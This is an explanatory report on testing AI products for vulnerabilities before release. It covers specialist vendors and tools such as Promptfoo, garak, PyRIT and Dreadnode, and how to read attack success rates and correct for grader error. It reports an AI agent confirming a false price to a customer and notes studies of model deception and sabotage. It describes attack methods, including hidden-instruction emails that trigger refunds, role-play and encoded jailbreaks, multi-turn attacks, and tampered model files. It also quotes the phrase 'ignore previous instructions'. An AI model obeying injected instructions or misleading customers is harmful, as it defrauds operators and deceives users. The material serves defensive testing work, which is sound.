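# Testing AI systems for vulnerabilities before release: specialist vendors, their tools and who owns them

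## What is tested before release, and who does the testing

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Companies build such models into products that answer customers, summarise documents and carry out office tasks. Before releasing a product, a careful company has testers attack it as an adversary would, so that it can fix the weak points first. Security people call this red teaming. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, when its targets were mostly older kinds of machine learning. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team had run more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Most companies have no such team. They run free software, subscribe to a testing platform or pay outsiders to attack for them, and a market of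 specialist vendors now serves them.

### Models, applications and agents

A tester's target is a bare model, an application or an agent. A bare model receives text and returns text. An application uses a model for a particular job. The company that built it adds instructions and often a store of documents or customer records for the model to draw on. An agent can also act, because its builders have connected the model to tools, which are functions it can call to send an email, change a database entry or move money.

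Testing a model on its own can miss faults in the product built around it. For example, a shop might use an agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds, running on a model that refuses to help with bombs or stolen passwords however a tester words the request. A stranger could send the agent a complaint with a line hidden in white text on a white background, stating that a manager has approved a £400 refund to a given card number. The model receives that line in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions and may well act on it. Doing so would not break the rules its developer trained into it, because issuing refunds is the agent's job. A tester who attacked only the model would therefore have been right to pass it. The fault is in the shop's design, which lets a program that reads strangers' email pay out money without any other check.

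In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces prompt injection to the way language models work. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) and has no firm internal line between instructions and data. The post therefore recommends treating the model as a deputy that anyone can confuse. At worst, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. The most useful protections are in ordinary code outside the model that limits what the agent can do, and a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger.

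Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, has staged a case much like the shop's. It built a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, one email gets the agent to list the files it draws on, and another gets it to send back the contents of a customer file. The agent also disclosed complete records from a test account at Salesforce, the customer-database company, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Zenity had an interest in a dramatic result, and no real customer lost any data. But Microsoft confirmed that the attack no longer works, which suggests there was a flaw to fix. Such attacks can also lose a company money. The security firm Tenable built a travel-booking agent on the same Microsoft platform and filled it with dummy customers.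 Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that a simple attack exposed credit-card details and cut the price of a trip to $0.

A model's test score may not carry over to a product built on it. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on its own and inside a six-agent sales assistant. The researchers collected 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked plainly, and had a second model reword each one over up to four rounds. Fifteen of the reworded requests succeeded. The researchers then inserted those 15 prompts at 29 points in the assistant. The prompts worked 57% of the time on average when presented as a user's message and 40% when presented as output from a tool, and the rate ranged from 13% to 87% depending on the insertion point. Some requests that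 had failed on the bare model succeeded once the attack took the agent's context into account, though these attacks had five rounds of rewording instead of four. The study covered one small model on a low reasoning setting, and the requests were for harmful text, not for actions such as refunds.

### The main weaknesses

The kettle email is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content the system reads that make it act against its user or operator. Many writers call this "indirect" prompt injection and use the plain term more broadly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the definition from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common security risks. It covers any input, even a legitimate user's, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend.

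A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid, and the attacker is usually the user. Role play is a common method. Wicaksono and colleagues succeeded 15 times against the bare model, nine times through role play and six times by pretending to have authority.

A data leak exposes confidential information to someone with no right to it, as when the shop's agent gives one customer's address to another. Tool misuse occurs when an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous requests, excessive permissions and poisoned input as causes. One weakness can also lead to another. For example, the £400 refund would be tool misuse caused by prompt injection.

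An AI system can act outside its policy without being attacked. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent in July 2026. A typing error in a company email had made it look as though a subscription price would more than double, and when a customer asked about it, the agent confirmed the false price.

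Many companies download models that others have trained, which exposes them to supply-chain attacks. Someone may have altered a model file so that it runs malicious code when loaded or makes the model misbehave when a certain phrase appears.

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, leaks of sensitive information second and excessive agency, which makes tool misuse possible, third. The ranking combines expert opinion with incident records, which match closely on leaks but differ sharply on prompt injection. Based on incidents alone, prompt injection would not have made the top ten. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean cases reach the public record. That may be right, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

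### Why ordinary security scanners miss them

An ordinary vulnerability scanner checks a system against a list of known flaws, such as a library version with a known security hole. Static analysis searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it. Both depend on code behaving the same way each time and on flaws having a recognisable form.

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the visitor's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee. A prompt injection can also be worded in endless ways, so a filter that blocks the phrase "ignore previous instructions" will miss the others. Jamieson O'Reilly, security adviser to the agent project OpenClaw, told Infosecurity Magazine that the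 field needs ways to detect "human-language malware".

Replies also vary from one run to the next, so a single clean reply proves little. Promptfoo's *LLM red teaming*, the guide to a widely used open-source testing tool, gives this variation as a reason to automate the work and run thousands of probes, each consisting of a test attack and the reply it gets. Some failures involve no faulty code. The same guide describes a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that a visitor talked into selling a 2024 Tahoe for $1. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Ian Webster noticed while leading language-model engineering at the chat company Discord that static analysis could not catch a model that promised a user something it had no authority to deliver. He went on to found Promptfoo, which OpenAI bought in March 2026.

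Conventional security work is still necessary. File inspection works fairly well for detecting tampered models, and the databases and servers around a model have the usual vulnerabilities. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompt injections in a little-used language to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. A tester who looked only at the model, or only at the code, would probably have missed this attack.

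### Vulnerability testing and capability evaluation

Everything so far concerns how someone can attack a system or make it fail. Capability evaluation tests the limits of what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a company network or give real help to someone making a pathogen. A shop whose agent leaks addresses can repair the agent, but a developer whose model turns out to be skilled at hacking has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with what safeguards.

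Vulnerability tests and capability tests overlap where safeguards restrict access to a dangerous capability, and some vendors do both. One is Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh start-up that tests models for several of the largest developers. The heading of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to tests for "harmful capabilities", but its chemical-weapons figures give the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A buyer could easily mistake these vulnerability results for a measure of how much each model knows about chemical weapons.

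A model's capability also affects which attacks are worth trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a large model may obey a malicious instruction written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits, while a smaller model is immune because it cannot decode the instruction.

OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation distinguishes "evals", which measure whether a system behaves as intended, from red teaming, which examines how it behaves under hostile or unexpected input. A product can do well on evals and badly in red teaming.

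### First, second and third parties

Test reports often describe the tester as a first, second or third party, but "second party" has two meanings. In AI research, first-party testing is done in-house, second-party testing by a contractor, and third-party testing independently, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) sets out. The international standard for conformity assessment, which covers product testing and certification in general, defines the second party as someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser, as Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) records. A bank that attacks a supplier's chatbot before buying it is therefore a second party under the standard, while in AI research the second party is a firm the supplier hired. The two have opposing interests, since the bank gains by finding faults and the hired firm wants to keep the supplier as a client.

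The standard's third party must be independent of both the provider and the user interests|

 in the product, under the companion entry in Electropedia. For a buyer, ownership is the easiest thing to check: a third-party tester neither built the target nor belongs to whoever did. A vendor in a developer's pay can pass that check, and what its independence is worth then depends on the contract. With the largest models, outside testing typically happens when the developer opts in or pays for it, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

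### Kinds of tester

Open-source tools are the cheapest way to start testing. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026) lists ten, including Promptfoo, which suits applications and agents, and garak, from the chip company NVIDIA, which scans a model for jailbreaks, injection and leaks. According to Promptfoo's guide, a run can cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. When a company's engineers run garak on their own product, the test is still first-party, no matter who wrote the software.

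Commercial platforms sell the same kind of attack as a managed service, usually with reporting and some protection for the live system. Mindgard finds and attacks a customer's models, applications and agents. HiddenLayer, which raised $100 million in September 2026, checks model files for tampering before deployment, attacks the models and then monitors them in use (SiliconANGLE, *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M*, 2026).

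Some testing relies on the inventiveness of crowds. Gray Swan's Arena pays contestants to break models and, according to its tracker, has hosted 19 challenges and 8.5 million conversations since September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacks on agents take more technical skill than attacks on chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the pool of capable and willing people has shrunk. Public contests use models with their safeguards on, but in private contests vetted participants under nondisclosure agreements sometimes attack models without safeguards. Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind helped sponsor the $300,000 in prizes for the autumn 2026 contest.

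Contractors to frontier labs, which develop the most capable models, work more directly on the models themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, to examine how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud, according to The Information's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*.

Government institutes test frontier models too. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, which also publishes Inspect, a free evaluation toolkit. METR, the leading non-profit evaluator, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that outside assessments of frontier models concentrate on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception, with comparatively little attention to platform-level controls. A company that builds on a well-assessed model therefore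 cannot assume that anyone has tested the part it is adding.

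## How an automated vulnerability test is run

In an automated test, a program writes hostile messages, sends them to the target system, collects the replies and marks each one as a pass or a fail. Promptfoo's tool is a useful example because its code is open and its documentation covers every step. A scan has four main parts, according to Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration*: a target, plugins, strategies and a purpose. A plugin generates attacks for one kind of weakness, such as leaks of personal data. A strategy changes how those attacks reach the target, for instance by spreading a request over several messages. The purpose is a written description of what the system is for and who may do what with it.

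Suppose the target is again the shop's agent that reads customers' emails and issues refunds. If anyone else owns part of the system, the shop needs their permission before testing it. OpenAI, which sells a managed red-teaming service alongside the free tool, tells customers to submit only code and assets that they own or have express authority to test.

### Describing the target

The tester first connects the software to the target. Promptfoo's *Architecture* mentions more than 30 kinds of connection, including direct access to a model, an interface for other programs, and a web browser that the software operates as a customer would. The connection determines what the test covers, so a scan of the shop's underlying model alone would miss the refund fault. Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains that Promptfoo runs on the tester's machine, so it can attack a system that the public cannot yet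 reach.

The tester then writes the purpose, which Promptfoo uses both to write attacks that fit the application and to judge the replies. A description with too little detail makes both worse. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* compares two descriptions of a staff chatbot. The first is a single sentence stating that this is a company chatbot for employees. The second specifies that the user is a basic employee, who may read the holiday and expenses policies but not confidential documents or plans for acquisitions. With only the first, a grader has no basis for deciding whether a reply about an upcoming acquisition is a failure.

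The shop's description should state that customers may see only their own orders, that refunds go back to the card used for payment, and how large a refund must be to need staff approval. If the system treats some users differently from others, the tester can define several contexts, such as a logged-in customer and an administrator. Promptfoo then generates and grades a separate set of attacks for each context.

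Some products fill in part of the description automatically. Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026) announces a profiler that gathers details such as the target's use, base model and architecture, and combines them with what the user supplies. A profiler can detect what a system does but not what its owner meant to allow, so if the shop's agent pays refunds to any card number it receives, the profiler might well record that as a feature.

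### Choosing risks and attack goals

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six groups, covering subjects such as illegal content, rival brands and broken access controls. Many will not suit a given target. For example, access-control attacks are pointless against a bare model, which has no user accounts, or an application in which all users have the same rights. Promptfoo recommends starting with a few plugins and adding more, since each one lengthens the run.

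Promptfoo also offers ready-made test sets based on published frameworks, including OWASP's lists and the EU's AI Act. These help a company show an auditor that it ran some test under every heading, but general lists don't include the shop's refund rules. The tester writes custom policies for those rules, and Promptfoo generates separate probes and a separate result for each policy. Two of its sample policies would suit the shop with few changes. One forbids disclosing another customer's order, and the other forbids refunds outside the return window without a manager-approved exception code. Promptfoo advises limiting each policy to one rule and stating any exceptions.

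The shop might choose eight categories: hidden instructions in emails, leaks of other customers' data, refunds outside policy, actions reserved for staff, disclosure of the agent's internal instructions, false statements about prices, unauthorised promises, and harmful content. Each category needs attack goals, which are specific things the test tries to make the agent do, such as revealing the address on a stranger's order.

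Goals can come from a fixed library or from a model that writes them for each test. With a library, every target receives the same attacks, so a tester can compare two models, or this month's version with last month's. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* lists more than 190 "probes", which are modules that may each send many prompts. Garak runs all the active ones by default. Promptfoo also includes several research datasets as plugins. However, a library won't contain anything about the shop, and AI developers can read it too and may have trained their models to refuse exactly those prompts.

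Generated attack goals fit the application better than prewritten ones. Promptfoo gives its attacker model a description of the application's purpose, and the model writes five tests per plugin by default. Scans that use different attacks are hard to compare, but Promptfoo saves each set to a file that a tester can rerun after a fix.

The quality of generated attacks depends on the attacker model, and a well-behaved commercial model may refuse to write them. *Red teaming quickstart*, the guide to Strands Agents' toolkit for building and testing agents, warns that the toolkit's default model can decline to play the attacker, which results in errored attacks. A tester who overlooks those errors will think the target faced more attacks than it did. Promptfoo warns that some model providers, such as Anthropic, may disable an account that generates harmful test cases. Promptfoo writes attacks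 through its own remote service by default. Users can generate everything locally instead, but Promptfoo says the resulting attacks are usually poor, and some plugins work only through the remote service. A company with a confidential system therefore has to weigh better attacks against sending a description of that system to Promptfoo, which OpenAI now owns.

### Varying the delivery

A target may refuse a request in one form and grant it in another, so the tester sends each goal in several ways, starting with the plain version as a baseline. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, by Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) of the specialist vendor Dreadnode, distinguishes two ways of altering the request. Ordinary code can encode the text or swap its letters, quickly and with the same result every time. Other changes need a language model, such as translating the request or rewriting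 it in the voice of someone with authority. These read more like a real attacker's requests, but they vary from run to run. According to the paper, both kinds of change work because safety training has mostly used English text in standard formatting.

An attacker model can also adapt its messages to the target's replies. If the target refuses, the attacker changes its approach and tries again until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. In a multi-turn attack, it starts a conversation with something harmless and gradually moves towards the goal.

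Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* rates these methods by cost and by how much they raise the attack success rate, the share of probes or goals on which the target fails. Most fixed transformations cost little and score 20–30%, but Promptfoo says they are easy to detect and that developers have often patched their models against them. Its best adaptive single-message attacker and most of its multi-turn attackers score 70–90%, all at high cost. These are a vendor's rough ratings of its own methods, and the order could easily reverse for a particular target, but they suggest that a scan using only encoded prompts is a weak test.

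Multi-turn attacks work only on a target that remembers the conversation, so running them wastes money if the shop's agent handles each email separately. Testing for hidden instructions matters much more for such an agent, because the likely attacker is a stranger who writes an email. Promptfoo has a plugin that inserts instructions into one of the fields that make up the agent's prompt, and the shop could use it on the text of the email. A separate strategy plants instructions in web pages, for agents that browse. PyRIT, the open-source framework from Microsoft's red team, can run a similar attack in two stages. It first places a document in a storage account, which Microsoft also treats as a target, and then prompts a model that reads from that account.

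Testers also choose which languages to use. Promptfoo can generate the same tests in any language, such as Bengali or Swahili, and recommends trying languages with little training data because safeguards are often weaker in them. Each added language requires another full set of tests.

### Sending the probes

In an adaptive Promptfoo scan, the software requests an attack, sends it to the target and evaluates the reply. If the attack fails, the software writes a follow-up with the earlier attempts as context, and repeats this until one works or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. Other scans work through a list of prompts. garak sends each prompt five times by default, which helps because a prompt that fails four times may work on the fifth. A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between repeating prompts and trying new ones.

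The test should run on a copy of the system with invented customers and no real money, because a successful attack on a live refund agent would issue refunds. The stored results also need protection. *PyRIT Assess*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, recommends keeping PyRIT's records in an isolated environment with access controls because they contain harmful prompts, the replies to them and possibly leaked data.

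A tester can attack the system as a black box, seeing only what a user would see, or with access to its inner workings. Black-box testing needs little setup, works on a product bought from a supplier, and gives the tester the same view as most outside attackers. But the agent's replies can mislead the tester. The shop's agent might answer "I'm sorry, I can't do that" after it has paid the refund, or announce a refund that it never made. To check what the agent did, the tester needs a trace, a log of each step it took, including the tools it called and the values it passed to them. A company testing its own agent has little reason to test without a trace.

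Deeper access includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. With these, a program can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to comply. Dreadnode offers many such attacks. Promptfoo has one, rated as high cost with an increase of only 0–10% in attack success, so few buyers testing an application would gain much from it.

### Grading the replies

A rule is the simplest grader. For the shop, a rule could check whether the agent called the refund tool with a card number other than the customer's. Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics* covers rules that check which tools an agent used, in what order and with what values, provided the tester has traces. A rule can also look for planted data, such as a made-up customer's address, which shows a leak if it appears in a reply. Rules cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict each time, but they catch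 only problems someone thought of in advance. A Promptfoo (2025) code change added an extreme version, which skips the model grader and passes or fails a reply according to whether the system blocked it. This is a fair test of a filter, but it doesn't check the contents of replies that get through.

A classifier is a smaller model trained to sort text into categories such as toxic and harmless. It is quick and suits checking large volumes of text for offensive content. A classifier for toxic language would not detect the refund, because the agent can issue it in polite language.

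Promptfoo uses a language model as the grader for most red-team tests. The model reads the purpose, the criteria and the target's reply, then returns a verdict, a score and a reason. It can judge replies that no rule covers, but it also makes mistakes, sometimes enough to change the result of a scan. Promptfoo can also give a grading model the trace and ask whether the agent achieved a stated goal. When the stakes justify the extra work, the shop should use both kinds of grading, with a rule to check the payment and a model to judge what the agent told the customer.

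Testers can adjust a model grader with written guidance and sample verdicts. Promptfoo's example is a financial assistant that is allowed to discuss investment funds by name but not to recommend one. Without guidance, a grader might fail every reply that mentions a fund.

Some settings change the verdicts without any visible sign. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* names GPT-5 as the default grader for red-team scans, while the newer page on model-graded metrics names GPT-6 Sol as the built-in OpenAI grader. For general model-graded checks, the default also depends on which company's access keys the software finds, so two engineers running the same test file could get different graders. In one configuration, the target model grades its own replies. A test report should therefore state which model and version did the grading. It should also explain the scale, because Promptfoo gives 0 to a complete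 violation and 1 to a clean pass, while Dreadnode gives 1 to a target that fully complied with the attacker.

If Promptfoo cannot parse a reply, it counts the reply as an error, separate from passes and failures. Reviewers can read the grader's reason for each verdict and overrule the verdict.

### From failed probes to findings

A failed probe becomes a finding once the report records what went wrong, how serious it is and how to repeat it. Promptfoo's findings give the type of weakness, its severity, the attack method and suggested fixes, and the logs contain the raw input and output. Promptfoo sets severity by plugin, from low to critical, and the user can change it. Dreadnode bases severity on both the category and the grader's score. Dheekonda and colleagues describe tool misuse as critical and bias as high at scores of 0.9 or above. From 0.7 up to 0.9, tool misuse is high and bias is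 medium, and any score from 0.5 up to 0.7 is medium.

Neither method accounts for what a particular company could lose. An agent that can refund at most £5 would get the same rating for the same weakness as one that can refund £5,000. Someone who knows the business has to re-rank the list, and should also group the failures by cause, since forty successful attacks on the refund tool may all result from one missing check on the card number.

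Before asking engineers for a fix, the tester should repeat the successful attack several times and record how often it works. An attack that works once in 20 attempts is still a finding, because an attacker can send 20 emails. Promptfoo's retry strategy adds past failures to later scans, which are then likely to catch a weakness that returns after the system changes. Dreadnode's software writes each test as a Python script that an engineer can inspect and rerun.

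### A scan of 600 probes

The size of a scan is easy to work out in advance. A Promptfoo example file hosted by DagsHub gives the formula: tests per plugin, times the number of plugins, times one plus the number of strategies. Suppose the shop uses its eight categories with 15 goals each, which makes 120 goals. It sends each goal plainly and in four other ways:

15 × 8 × (1 + 4) = 600 probes

Each probe needs one call to the target and, if a model does the grading, one call to the grader, for a total of at least 1,200 calls. Writing the goals takes some extra calls, and having a model rewrite them for two of the four deliveries can add as many as 240 more.

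The price depends on the length of the texts and the models used. If the target reads 1,500 tokens per probe, including the shop's instructions, and writes 300, while the grader reads 2,000 and writes 200, the whole scan uses 2.1 million tokens read and 0.3 million written. At an assumed $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, it costs $10.80, or about $1 with a model at a tenth of those rates. A grader that reasons before answering, as Promptfoo's built-in OpenAI grader does, would write more. A thousand extra tokens per verdict would add $9 at the higher rates.

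Adaptive attackers change this estimate because they can make many attempts at each goal. Dreadnode's *Using the CLI* lists a default of 100 iterations for one attack. If the shop ran that attack on all 120 goals, with one call each to the attacker, target and grader per attempt, the total could reach 36,000 calls. If each attacker call read 2,000 tokens and wrote 500, the total cost would be about $380 at the same assumed prices. Attacks that succeed early would lower the cost.

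Software fees may not add much for a small team. Promptfoo's free plan includes 10,000 red-team probes a month, according to Sacra's *Garak Pressures Promptfoo's Free Tier*. People's time is likely to cost more than the tokens. If 60 of the 600 probes fail and a reviewer spends five minutes on each failure, the review takes five hours, not including time to check a sample of the passes or fix anything.

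### What the tools leave to people

The main tools divide the work between software and staff differently.

| Tool | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Writes attacks for the described application, sends and grades them, drafts a report | Describe the system and its rules, choose risks, correct grades |
| garak | Runs a large standard library, with matching detectors to judge the replies | Pick the relevant attacks, check the hits, test the application's own rules some other way |
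| PyRIT | Runs ready-made scenarios or attacks assembled from parts | Set objectives, choose attacks and scorers, interpret the scores |
| Dreadnode | Picks attacks and scorers for a goal stated in plain language, runs them and drafts a report | State the goal, redirect the agent, reclassify findings |
| Shade | Attacks a deployed system repeatedly and reports the weaknesses | Agree the setup with Gray Swan, decide what to fix |

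garak is a sensible baseline for a model or a simple chatbot. Its report gives a failure rate for each attack module and a separate log of the successful attacks. Rubinlake's *Garak Assess* notes that a full run can take hours and recommends starting with a small, relevant set of probes.

PyRIT gives an experienced tester more control. Its makers compare its components to Lego bricks. The tester combines datasets, attacks, converters that alter the prompts, targets, scorers, and a memory that stores the results. Rubinlake warns that choosing among the components takes security expertise. Microsoft has since made PyRIT easier to start using with a single command, documented in *PyRIT Scanner*, that runs a packaged scenario, such as jailbreaks or data leakage, against a chosen target. Microsoft also sells a hosted service that runs PyRIT's attacks as automated scans.

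Dreadnode also automates the choice of attack. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT force testers to adapt to the software by writing code or configuration files and interpreting the output. In their alternative, the tester types a goal, and an AI agent picks the method, writes the script, runs it and files the results. They report a success rate of about 85% against Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in 2025, without any human-written code. This shows that the agent can run a test from start to finish, but Scout was an easy target by 2026. Dreadnode's *AI Red Teaming* now has more than 100 attack strategies and 600 ways of transforming a prompt, up from 45 and 450 in the May 2026 paper. The larger selection helps only if the agent chooses well from it, and the tester still has to know which goals matter.

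According to *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, Gray Swan's Shade tests a customer's exact combination of model, prompts, data and tools, using attack patterns drawn from more than 1.8 million attempts by people in the company's public contests. That is a plausible advantage over a library of published attacks. Gray Swan promises reproducible test cases and recommended fixes, but its *AI Vulnerability Assessment* does not explain how Shade grades a reply. Customers arrange access through the sales team and should ask to see the grading criteria and some raw transcripts before signing. The company also sells manual testing by top contestants for systems that the automated product cannot handle well.

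There is some evidence that automated attacks succeed more often than manual ones. Dheekonda and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mulla and colleagues of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Skilled participants may be more likely to automate, which would explain part of the gap, and a challenge with a known solution is easier to automate than a search for unknown faults. Microsoft's attack through a little-used language required people who understood how the parts of that product fitted together.

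### Scanning model files

Static scanning is a separate kind of test that checks downloaded model files for malicious code without sending the model any probes. The best-known risky format is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, which lets a file specify functions to call during loading. An attacker who alters a pickle file can take over the machine that loads it before the model produces any output, so testing the model's replies would not prevent the attack.

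Promptfoo's scanner, ModelAudit, reads a file's structure without loading it. Promptfoo engineer Chhabria reports in *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit* that it covers more than 42 formats. He argues that many older scanners flag only functions on a list of known dangerous ones, so an attacker needs just one function that is missing from the list. His team reported seven such gaps in two widely used scanners, and the maintainers fixed them. ModelAudit instead starts from a list of permitted functions, which catches more but may flag harmless files when a software update changes how a program saves its models. Chhabria reports no false positives in a final run on 100 models.

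In the post's examples, ModelAudit flagged four public models that most other scanners had passed, but the name of the clearest case indicates that it is a demonstration of how to get past scanners. Two others were rated "critical" for using a loading method that attackers also use. That does not prove that anyone planted malicious code, so whoever receives such a flag still has to find out what the file does.

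Chhabria recommends the safetensors format, which stores a model without executable code, when there is a choice. He cites a 2025 study that found about 45% of popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection, still use pickle. A safetensors file can still contain a backdoor, such as a trigger phrase trained into the model, because that behaviour is in the weights. Promptfoo says ModelAudit looks for possible signs of such backdoors, but a clean scan cannot rule them out. If the shop rents its model over the internet, it has no file to scan and must rely on the provider for this check.

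## How to read the results

The shop's scan sent 600 probes, five versions of each of 120 attack goals. Suppose the grader flags 48 of the replies as failures. A report will usually give this as an attack success rate of 8% (48 out of 600).

### One scan, several success rates

Testers use "attack success rate" for two figures. One is the share of probes that succeed, which is 8% here. The other is the share of goals that the attacker achieves at least once, which cannot be calculated from the 48 flags alone. If every flag belongs to a different goal, the attacker achieved 48 of the 120 goals, or 40%. If the flags fall on as few goals as possible, the attacker achieved only ten, or about 8%.

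The per-probe rate is useful for comparing two runs of the same probes. The per-goal rate is closer to what the shop needs to know, because a fraudster whose email fails can send another. The per-goal rate rises with the number of tries, so a figure of 40% means little unless the report also gives that number, such as five. Either rate can also hide differences between categories. Each of the shop's eight categories has 75 probes, and if all 48 flags were for refunds outside policy, the per-probe rate would be 64% in that category and zero in the other seven.

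Published comparisons sometimes calculate success rates differently for each method. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method took the best of 392 replies for each goal, while the older one got a single reply. To measure the effect of repetition alone, the Microsoft team sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2, an open model from 2023. They sent each request 50 times with the model's randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that counted as harmful.

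### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The 8% also includes replies that the grader misjudged. Suppose the shop has compared the grader with human verdicts and found that it catches 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of safe replies (its specificity). If the true failure rate is t, the grader will flag 90% of the failures and 5% of everything else:

flagged share = 0.90 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)

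Solving for t gives the corrected rate:

t = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

t = (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

The target actually failed on about 21 of the 600 probes. The grader caught about 19 of those and wrongly flagged about 29 safe replies, so about 60% of the flags were false alarms. A target that never failed would still have collected about 30 flags, for an apparent success rate of 5%. Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders.

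Vendors may instead quote a grader's precision, which is the share of its flags that are correct. Precision depends on how common failures are. The shop's grader has a precision of 40% on this scan, but on a validation set in which half the replies are harmful, it would be 95%. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision. This works if the precision was measured on replies like those in the scan. With the 95% from the validation set, the shop would get 7.6%, more than twice the true rate.

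The corrected figure has a wide margin of error because the 90% and 95% are themselves estimates. If the shop based them on 100 real failures and 100 safe replies, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a range of zero to about 8% for the true rate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the safe replies, since another sample of 100 could easily have produced two or nine mistakes instead of five. Lee and colleagues advise labelling a few replies of each kind first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind adds more uncertainty. For a scan this small, it is simpler to have someone read all 48 flagged replies and then a random sample of the 552 passes.

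The correction works badly with a poor grader. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.85 for the shop's grader but only 0.2 for one that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of reply, so any error in the inputs is multiplied by five. Comparisons can also mislead. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but it makes different kinds of mistake on the two, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting both systems with one shared set of human labels can add bias. A buyer comparing two products needs a human-checked sample from each.

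False flags inflate the per-goal rate even more than the per-probe rate. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of safe replies, the chance that it flags at least one of five safe replies to a goal is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. About 27 of the shop's 120 goals would look broken on a target that never failed. With 100 tries per goal, nearly all of them would.

### How often graders are wrong

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) at Fujitsu's European research arm tested the graders in garak. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories against three models and marked the same replies with two graders: garak's default for each category, usually a simple rule such as a keyword match, and a language model. The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half the replies in six. The researchers then used another language model as a referee, after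 checking that it matched a person's verdicts on 93% of a 200-reply sample. In the disputed categories, the default graders agreed with the referee 72% of the time and the language-model grader 89%. Changing the grader could shift a category's attack success rate by up to 33 percentage points with no change in the target's behaviour.

In this study, switching from the default rules to the language model for grading in the few categories with the most to gain raised accuracy to 82% and cost 15 cents per scan. Switching in every category cost $5.25. The default rules still did better in four categories, so the best set-up used both.

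A language model can be a poor grader. Gao tested four graders on 596 replies that people had labelled. A classifier built for the job found 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of its flags was wrong. Three small chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful replies. Putting a polite refusal in front of the harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts and misled a human annotator twice. Gao used models with a few billion parameters and did not tune their instructions, so a grader built on a current frontier model should do much better, though only a comparison with human labels would show how much.

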